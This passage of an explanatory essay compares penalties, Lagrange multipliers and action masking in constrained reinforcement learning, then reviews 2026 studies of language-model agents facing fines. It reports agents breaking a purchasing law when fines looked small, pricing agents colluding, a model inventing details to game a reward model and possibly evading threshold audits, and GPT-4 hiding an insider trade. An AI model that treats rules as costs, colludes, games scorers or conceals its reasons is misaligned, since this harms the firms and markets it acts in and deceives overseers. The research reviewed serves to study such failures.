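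λ ← λ + η × (average cost − d),

but never lets λ fall below zero. The step size η sets how fast the coefficient moves. It goes up while the agent is over the limit and down while the agent is under it. NHTSA, by contrast, raised the fuel economy penalty only once in four decades, whatever carmakers did.

Suppose the programmer allows an average of 0.3 hazard entries per episode in the grid. An agent that takes the hazard route in a share p of episodes earns 10 + 6p on average, so the best policy is to take that route as often as the limit permits. An agent that does this crosses the hazard in 30% of episodes and earns an average of 11.8, while complying fully with the limit. A good training method will therefore lead the agent to use the whole allowance. Only a limit of zero makes the safe route the best policy in every episode.

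The multiplier λ ends up hovering around 6, the shadow price of the limit, because the agent takes the hazard route while λ is below 6 and the safe route while it is above. With a step size of 1, each round on the hazard route raises λ by 0.7 and each round on the safe route lowers it by 0.3. Three rises cancel seven falls, so the agent takes the hazard route in 30% of rounds on average, as the limit allows. But at any given moment it may be taking the hazard route every time or never, so stopping training at the wrong point would produce a policy well over the limit. Damping these swings helps the agent settle on a mixture of the two routes.

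No fixed coefficient does this reliably. Below 6 the agent always crosses the hazard, above 6 it never does, and at exactly 6 it has no reason to prefer one share of crossings to another. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which even that exact value fails. Each increase in violation brings a larger gain than the last, so a violation of 0.5 gains about 0.13 points while a violation of 1 gains 1 point. The best choice is then to violate fully if the coefficient is below 1 and not at all if it is above 1. No fixed coefficient could produce a violation of exactly 0.5, but a damped Lagrange multiplier reached the limit at every level they tried.

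They also argue that a limit is easier to hold people to. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.5 visibly relaxes a requirement, whereas lowering the coefficient from 7 to 5 may do the same thing but looks like routine tuning. They accept that fixed coefficients suit soft preferences, where the programmer wants a trade-off, as with a pollution tax. They also point out that a model that meets a constraint in training may violate it on new data.

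### Proportional and squared penalties

A programmer can also penalize the agent only for the excess over a limit, as the regulator did with the firm. Whether full compliance is possible then depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose the limit in the grid is still 0.3 and the agent takes the hazard route in a larger share p of episodes. A proportional penalty deducts k × (p − 0.3) from its average reward, and a squared penalty deducts k × (p − 0.3)².

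The proportional penalty rises by the same amount for each extra percentage point on the hazard route. When k is above 6, that amount exceeds the reward from the extra point, so the agent stops exactly at the limit. With the squared penalty, a very small excess adds almost no penalty, so the agent always goes over the limit. It continues until any further increase would add as much penalty as reward, which happens at an excess of 3/k.

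| Coefficient k | Share of episodes on the hazard route, proportional penalty | Share, squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 90% |
| 7 | 30% | 73% |
| 30 | 30% | 40% |
| 300 | 30% | 31% |

At a coefficient of 5, the squared penalty works better because it penalizes each further increase in the excess more heavily than the last. But it never quite brings the crossing rate down to 30%. With a limit of zero and a squared penalty of 300, the agent would still cross the hazard in 1% of episodes.

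*CSPO* (2026), a paper on a method for training under constraints, states that smooth penalties, such as squared ones, typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient grows without bound, but certain penalties with a kink at the constraint's limit can match it at a finite coefficient. Very large coefficients make training noisier and can leave the agent overcautious.

Squared penalties remain in use because training methods follow slopes, and the slope of a squared penalty doesn't jump at the limit. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) builds its method on a squared penalty but uses a proportional one when analysing problems that already have kinks.

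### Robots that ran out of bounds

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gave the clearest early demonstration. In one task, a simulated robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. The zone had no walls, so only the cost for leaving it could keep the robot inside. In the other task, robots collected apples while avoiding bombs.

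The researchers also compared fixed penalty coefficients of 1, 5 and 50 with a four-legged robot on the circle task. At 1, the robot pursued the reward and ran up very high costs. At 5, it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward. They reported no results for values between 1 and 5, so a usable one may exist there, but a programmer would have had to find it by trial and error, and it might not work for another robot.

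A Lagrange multiplier did better, but it adjusted too slowly when the robot learned a new skill. The four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. Leaving the safe zone was suddenly worth much more, and violations jumped before the multiplier had risen enough to deter it. On a simpler robot, the researchers tried starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of zero, which secured compliance but could sharply reduce the reward. They doubted that this would help in general, because the multiplier may have fallen again by the time an agent discovers a new skill.

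Their own method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), recalculates the coefficient at every update. It looks for the small change in policy that adds the most reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. It held costs close to the limit in all their tests. They also used a separate model to predict the probability that the robot was about to enter an unsafe area, and added that probability to the cost, so the robot began to incur cost before it entered.

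This success did not carry over to a harder set of tests introduced two years later. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, presented Safety Gym, a collection of simulated rooms in which a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. The rooms contain forbidden areas, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins, and their layout changes every episode. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit was an average cost of 25 per episode, so a robot could spend 2.5% of its time in unsafe contact and still comply.

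They ran 18 versions of these tasks and compared each method with PPO, a standard training method that ignores the cost. In this table, PPO scores 1 on every measure:

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit after training | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO, a similar method, with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
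| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multipliers removed almost all of the excess cost, but also two-thirds or more of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward, but also most of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues noted that this contradicted the 2017 result, and attributed it to CPO's approximations working poorly on harder tasks. They had also left out the model that predicted unsafe entries, which may have made some difference.

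The last column reflects unsafe events during training, which the finished agent's behavior no longer shows. Agents trained with methods like these have to experience unsafe events to learn about them, so even the agents that ended up compliant had already hit many vases. Those collisions are harmless in a simulation but would matter for a robot learning in a real factory.

A robot can stay close to its cost limit without doing its task, because a robot that gets nowhere will rarely break a vase. When a four-legged robot called Doggo was trained using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, its cost was close to the limit, but its average reward was 0.0. PPO without the multiplier had taught Doggo to move around well, so the obstacle seems to have been the constraint rather than the walking.

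### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed penalty alongside the newer methods on a much larger scale. They used eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, trained most agents ten times from different random starting points, and counted an agent as safe if its average cost stayed below 25. Faster simulation let them finish the experiments in two weeks, when they estimated the same work would have taken nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym.

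| How the method treats cost | Safe at level 1 (of 8 tasks) | Safe at level 2 | Safe at level 3 | Best reward among safe methods (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it (PPO) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Subtracts it from reward (PPOCost) | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lagrange multiplier (PPOLag) | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Raises the penalty while the agent is over the limit (P3O) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Restricts each change in policy (FOCOPS) | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

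Subtracting the penalty from the reward worked nearly as well as any other method on the easiest tasks but failed on most of the harder ones. Higher levels have more hazards or stricter rules, so the agent has to work harder and give up more reward to avoid violations. A deduction that was large enough at level 1 may be too small at level 3, where the agent can earn more by breaking the rules and accepting the deduction. The multiplier avoids this problem because it keeps rising until the agent complies.

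The multiplier was safe in 23 of the 24 cases but earned the best safe reward in only two. Part of that gap comes from tuning, so not all of the lost reward in such tables should be attributed to safety. On one task, Tomilin and colleagues changed the limit on how far the policy can move in each update, a setting unrelated to safety. The reward of three constrained methods, including this one, rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

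Agents that had to learn from camera images did worse on both counts. On five of the eight tasks, none of the methods tested, including the one that ignored the cost, learned anything useful. On the other three, the constrained methods gave up reward and still did not reliably stay within the limit.

Most of this research still tests agents against a limit that permits some violations. *SGPC* (2026) uses a limit of 25 by default and also tries 15 and 5. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero for every method it compares and reports the probability of staying safe as well as the reward.

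An average can also hide very bad episodes. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a simulated car trained with a Lagrange multiplier exceeded the cost limit in 20.8% of 1,200 test episodes and exceeded four times the limit in 13.2%, so most of its violations were large. An agent that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode has the same average as one that incurs 125 in one episode out of five and none in the other four, so both meet an average limit of 25. That may be acceptable if the cost stands for scratches on a wall, but if a cost of 125 means that the car has hit someone, the programmer needs to limit the worst episodes rather than the average.

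### Penalties that stop the learning

The four-legged robot that never earned any reward at a coefficient of 5 had the opposite problem from an agent that accepts the penalty and carries on. An agent has to explore to find a good policy, and exploring leads it into hazards. If the penalty for each hazard is too large, the agent may learn to do nothing.

Suppose an episode in the grid lasts at most 20 steps and the agent loses 1 point per step, even when standing still. An untrained agent wanders, enters a hazard twice per episode on average and reaches the goal near the end of one episode in ten. It earns −18 − 2λ on average, whereas standing still earns −20. Standing still is therefore better whenever the penalty coefficient λ is above 1, but keeping a trained agent off the hazard route requires a coefficient above 6. A penalty large enough to deter a trained agent may thus prevent an untrained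 one from ever finding the safe route. The untrained agent might still learn to explore without touching hazards, but it must do so before it learns to stand still. Starting with a low coefficient and raising it later gives the agent more time.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, measured something similar in a simple strategy game. The agent controlled a worker that gathered resources, and it could waste a turn by giving an order to an empty square or to the opponent's units. They tried several penalties for these invalid actions, and also tried "masking", which removes some of the invalid choices before the agent picks. The table gives the average reward:

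| Map size | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.01 | No penalty | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 24 × 24 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

On the smallest map, a light penalty helped the agent and a heavy one made it fail. On the larger maps, the size of the penalty hardly mattered, because agents with no penalty failed too. An agent picking units at random would choose a valid one 12.5% of the time on the smallest map but only about 0.3% on the largest, so it rarely found anything useful to learn.

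On the 10 × 10 map, agents without a penalty gave about 193 invalid orders in an episode of at most 200 steps, while agents with a penalty gave none. The penalized agents had learned to avoid losing points, but they gathered almost nothing.

Programmers sometimes end the episode as soon as the agent does something forbidden. Like revoking a licence, this imposes a fixed loss for a violation, because the agent forfeits everything it could still have earned. In the original grid, an agent that hits the hazard on its second step would finish with −2 instead of the 10 it could have earned on the safe route, so it would avoid the hazard even if λ were zero.

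But if continuing loses the agent more reward than stopping, it has a reason to break the rule. Suppose the goal is worth only 5. The safe route then earns −5 and running into the hazard still earns −2, so the agent goes straight to the hazard. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found this in a simulated pendulum. Training could settle on tipping the pendulum far enough to end the episode, which avoided further negative reward. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) mentions a game-playing agent that deliberately died before a level where points were harder to score at first.

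Programmers can fix this by penalizing the ending itself or by giving the agent a bonus for every step it keeps going. In the grid, an extra penalty of more than 3 for ending the episode in the hazard would make the safe route best again. A bonus of 1 per step would also work because it would cancel the penalty for walking. With a bonus of 3, however, the agent would earn more reward by standing around for 20 steps than by going to the goal.

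### Taking the action away

Masking succeeded where penalties failed because it makes the forbidden action unavailable instead of relying on the agent's calculation, much as an advertising platform might reject an ad outright. Before the agent acts, its neural network gives each possible action a probability. The mask sets the probability of forbidden actions to practically zero and scales up the rest. If the agent has four equally likely actions and the mask removes one, each of the others goes from 25% to about 33%.

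In the grid, a mask that blocks every step into the hazard leaves only the safe route, whether the short route takes 4 steps or 2 and whether the goal is worth 20 points or 20,000. A penalty coefficient can't guarantee this, because a large enough gain outweighs any finite penalty. But a mask rules out only the actions it covers. The mask in the strategy game removed only invalid choices of unit and target, so agents could still give a valid unit an order it couldn't carry out.

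Masking also prevents agents from learning to avoid an action in places where it would be useful. In the computer game Craftax, the action "descend" works only on a staircase. An agent that can try it anywhere learns that it's useless in corridors, and because the same network handles every location, the agent also becomes less likely to descend at staircases it hasn't yet reached. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) found that for agents without a mask, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01% early in training. Agents with a mask kept it above roughly 50%. The unmasked agents eventually recovered, with a final score of 43.9 against 45.6 for the masked agents, but they wasted much of their training.

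An agent trained with a mask may not learn to avoid the actions the mask blocks. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, agents on the different maps picked an invalid unit between 64 and 165 times per episode, and their reward fell from 40 to between 17 and 34. Zabounidis and colleagues replaced the correct mask with the agent's own predictions of which actions were valid, and the score in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9. This was a harsh test, since the agent had never been trained to make such predictions and probably blocked actions it needed. When they trained the agent to recognise valid actions as well as to play, it scored 43.2 using its own predictions. An agent trained only with penalties has no mask to lose and keeps whatever caution it learned, but it may also have learned that some violations gain more reward than the penalty takes away.

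So removing actions depends heavily on recognising a violation before it happens, whereas a penalty needs only a record made afterwards. A larger penalty can also make up for violations that the software misses at random, but neither method works for hazards that it consistently misses. If the software misses the same half of the hazards every time, crossing those brings no penalty at any coefficient, and training will tend to lead the agent to them.

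A mask that misses only a few hazards can still leave a short route open. Suppose a grid has ten short routes, each across a different hazard, and the software detects 90% of hazards. The chance that it blocks all ten routes is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. In the other 65% of grids, at least one short route stays open, and an agent that finds it earns 16 instead of 10.

This is also the main objection to constraints. A limit on cost is only as good as the definition of cost, and critics say the constrained formulation just moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues replied that researchers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already do with rewards, and that prohibitions should transfer between tasks better than rewards. For example, a rule against hitting people is as useful to a robot that stacks boxes as to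 one that assembles furniture.

A mask can also block a safe action. If the software mistakes the only door to the goal for a hazard, the agent can never get through, whereas an agent facing a mistaken penalty of 7 could accept it and still reach a goal worth 20. For a robot with momentum, it's often unclear which action to remove. By the time the robot is about to slide into a vase, no action may stop it, so the software would have to recognise the danger several steps earlier.

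## Language-model agents facing fines

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can face a penalty during training or in use. During training, programmers can deduct points for unwanted answers, which changes the model itself, as it does a simulated robot. Once the model is in use, someone can tell it that an act carries a fine, and it can weigh the fine against the other information it has about the task. Only a few controlled studies have tested agents facing explicit fines, and those described here all date from 2026.

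### Audits and fines during training

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second program that scores answers in place of human judges. It can't check every fact, so the chatbot can learn to get higher scores than its answers deserve. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used one reward model that gave higher scores to confident detail than to honest uncertainty. A small model trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% of tests, up from 83% before training.

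They then added audits. An audited answer got its score from two larger, more reliable reward models. It also lost F points for every point by which the original reward model had overrated it, beyond a certain tolerance. Wang and colleagues varied the probability of an audit but kept the probability multiplied by F at 1, so by Becker's rule each version should have deterred equally. Other models then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training:

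| Probability of an audit | F | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare, severe fines had almost no effect. Training adjusts the model after each batch of 512 answers, and at a 2% audit rate only about ten of them are audited, so a huge fine on one or two answers dominates the adjustment. The result doesn't mean that the model enjoyed risk, which is what Becker inferred about criminals.

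Even without fines, audits improve training by replacing bad scores with better ones. With 5% audits and no fines, the model won 68.0% of comparisons, so the fines account for about two-thirds of the gain at that audit rate. Wang and colleagues didn't test 20% audits without fines, where the better scores probably matter more.

They also tried penalising length, which is common because reward models tend to favour long answers. The penalty kept answers short, at about 152 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model won only 60.4% of comparisons, fewer than with no penalty. Presumably some of the extra length had been useful.

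Penalising only what is detected can teach a model to conceal a behaviour instead of giving it up. Wang and colleagues found a faint sign of something similar when they audited only answers above a fixed threshold of suspicion. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, though the difference from random audits could be due to chance. The models were also very small by current standards, at one to two billion parameters.

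### A purchasing agent that knows the fine

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models in the role of Penny, a company's purchasing assistant. An employee asked Penny which of five suppliers should provide printer toner. The cheapest charged $2,800 but had no environmental certificate. The cheapest supplier with one charged $5,200 and took five days longer to deliver.

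The prompt described the rule in one of three ways. It stated that the law required certified suppliers, or merely that a law covered such purchases, or that a law existed but wasn't mandatory. It also mentioned either no fine or one of these:

- $2,400, with an audit "unlikely but possible"
- $4,800, with an audit "possible"
- $7,200, with an audit "likely"

If those words mean chances of 20%, 50% and 80%, the expected fines are $480, $2,400 and $5,760, against a saving of $2,400 from breaking the rule. The agents saw only the words. Okamoto and colleagues ran each combination 25 times per model. Averaging their results across the twelve models gives these rates of compliance:

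| How the prompt described the rule | No fine | $2,400 fine | $4,800 fine | $7,200 fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Law mentioned | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Explicitly optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

When the law required certified suppliers, adding a small, unlikely fine made agents break the rule more often, and larger fines reversed the effect. Gneezy and Rustichini expected the same pattern in daycare centres. When the rule was optional, even the small fine increased compliance. This fits the idea that fines crowd out a sense of obligation, since an optional rule creates little of it.

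The top row is the most reliable comparison because its prompts differed only in the text about audits and fines. In the other two rows, the prompts without a fine also contained remarks that the prompts with a fine lacked, such as a note that the legal department wanted Penny to be aware of the law. These remarks may explain part of the change in those rows.

Two Google models also account for two-thirds of the average drop in the top row. Under the small fine, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, while five of the twelve models stayed at 100%. With 25 trials, a rate near 50% could be off by about 18 percentage points either way, but these two models' drops are far too large to be chance.

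### Amount, probability or wording

The amount of the fine and its probability always rose together, so this experiment can't separate their effects. It does show that the agents weren't simply comparing costs. An agent that cared only about money would never comply when there was no fine or only the small one, would be roughly indifferent at $4,800 and would always comply at $7,200. But agents told that the law required certified suppliers complied 84% of the time when the fine was small. When the rule was optional, agents complied only 73% of the time under the largest fine, even though breaking the rule cost more on average than complying.

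The wording of the rule mattered most when there was no fine, changing average compliance by more than 80 percentage points. With a $7,200 fine, it still changed compliance by about 25 points. The name the prompt gave the payment had a less consistent effect. In one test with a $4,800 payment, Gemini 3 Flash complied 64% of the time when it was called a "fine", 60% when it was called a "surcharge" and 28% when it was called a "charge". The difference between a sanction and a price doesn't seem to explain these results, since "surcharge" sounds as commercial as "charge".

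The agents' response to a message from the company's board is the clearest sign that they weren't comparing the expected fine with the cost of complying. The message made cutting costs the top priority, but told staff to put savings first only where the expected fine was below the extra cost of complying. With a $7,200 fine, the certified supplier is cheaper if the chance of being caught is above one in three, and the prompt called an audit "likely". The board's policy therefore favoured compliance. Yet where the prompt merely mentioned the law, adding the message reduced average compliance from 92% to 29%, and to zero for both Google models. The agents seem to have responded to the board's emphasis on cost but not to the condition attached to it.

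Fines on other companies also influenced the agents. When the prompt gave the small fine and merely mentioned the law, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% after a message that another office had been fined. The paper mills reacted similarly to a neighbour's fine. However, the message put the other office's fine at $4,800, twice the amount in the prompt, so the agent may have been responding to a larger fine as well as a higher risk of being fined.

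The agents were mostly open about their violations. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the answer mentioned the rule or its enforcement, so a manager reading it would have had some warning. Okamoto and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. There, GPT-4 acted as a share trader under pressure from its manager, made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasons.

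### Fines for collusion

Penny made a single decision and never learned whether an audit followed, whereas agents in market simulations decide repeatedly and can see how fines affect their profits.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices as rival sellers for 300 rounds. Nobody told them to collude, but with one version of the instructions their prices averaged 0.569 on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered the average to 0.242.

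In another condition, Garra gave no warning and deducted money from the sellers' profits without explaining why. Each round's deduction was

chance of detection × overcharge accumulated so far,

and the chance of detection rose with the price. The index fell to 0.080. The agents' notes contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator, so they were probably responding to lower profits alone and not to any message that high prices were wrong. There were only seven runs per condition, though, and with a different set of instructions prices were already slightly below the competitive level.

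Fines had little effect in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), which used a much smaller DeepSeek model. Another copy of the model acted as a "Warden" and set the fines. A similar profit-based index of collusion fell from 0.442 to 0.393, a change well within the margin of error.

The Warden's fines, usually a few percent of profit, were probably too small. Without fines, each seller averaged 27.36 in profit per round, compared with 22.30 under full competition, so a fine would have had to take about 18% of profit to cancel the gain. Garra's deductions also ended up below 5% of profit, but by then prices had fallen close to the competitive level. If the sellers had kept their prices high, the deductions would have kept growing.

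In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) imposed much heavier fines. Two firms chose how much of two goods to produce, and could collude by each taking over the market for one good. Every round, software checked the public market data for signs of collusion. The fine started at 35% of a firm's profit for that round and rose to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations, with a minimum of $200. If a firm can avoid the fine by competing, a 35% fine that is sure to be imposed makes collusion unprofitable unless it raises profit by more than 54%, and a 100% fine makes collusion unprofitable however much it raises profit.

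In 90 runs of each condition, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rules, 44% with a written ban in the prompt and 5.6% with enforcement. The first fine didn't stop the agents, which incurred 427 in total, or nearly five per run. They also received warnings, occasional suspensions and advice on how to regain good standing, so the drop can't be attributed to fines alone. The software also checked for some of the same signs that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to measure collusion, so part of what the agents learned may have been to keep those numbers down.

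The written ban raised the average collusion score of one model, GPT-5 Mini, from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale from 0 to 4. But in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a plain instruction to avoid collusion worked on the same model without any fine, and prices fell from 57% above the study's benchmark to 29% below it. A ban can therefore work or fail on the same model, depending on the task and probably on the ban's wording.

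### What simulated fines can predict

The model doesn't pay a simulated fine, but it wouldn't pay a real one either, because the company that uses the agent would. Differences in what the agent sees matter more. Penny's prompt put the rule, the fine and the odds of an audit in a few lines just before the list of suppliers. A real purchasing agent might have to find the rule in a long policy document, and might never learn what the fine is. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so Okamoto and colleagues wrote the request as a casual workplace message to make the test harder to recognise.

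Agents can also incur fines without deciding that the violation is worth the fine. In *Business Arena* (2026), models ran a simulated business and incurred fines when they traded without the required approvals. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, or about $2,280 per violation, while the stronger models Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalised violations. Weaker models generally did worse, which suggests that many of them failed to keep track of the approvals.

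Agents can treat a rule as negotiable even when no fine is attached to it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave twelve models performance targets that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. Violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and most models broke the rules at least a quarter of the time.

Models differ so much that a result for one is a poor guide to another, and a company would do better to test the agent it plans to use. Okamoto and colleagues advise leaving the size of the fine out of the prompt for models like Gemini 3 Flash, so that they don't treat it as a business cost. That makes sense for a small fine attached to a clear requirement, but leaving it out would have made violations much more common where the prompt only mentioned the law. In that case, Gemini complied 86% of the time when the prompt included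 the $7,200 fine and 40% when it mentioned no fine.
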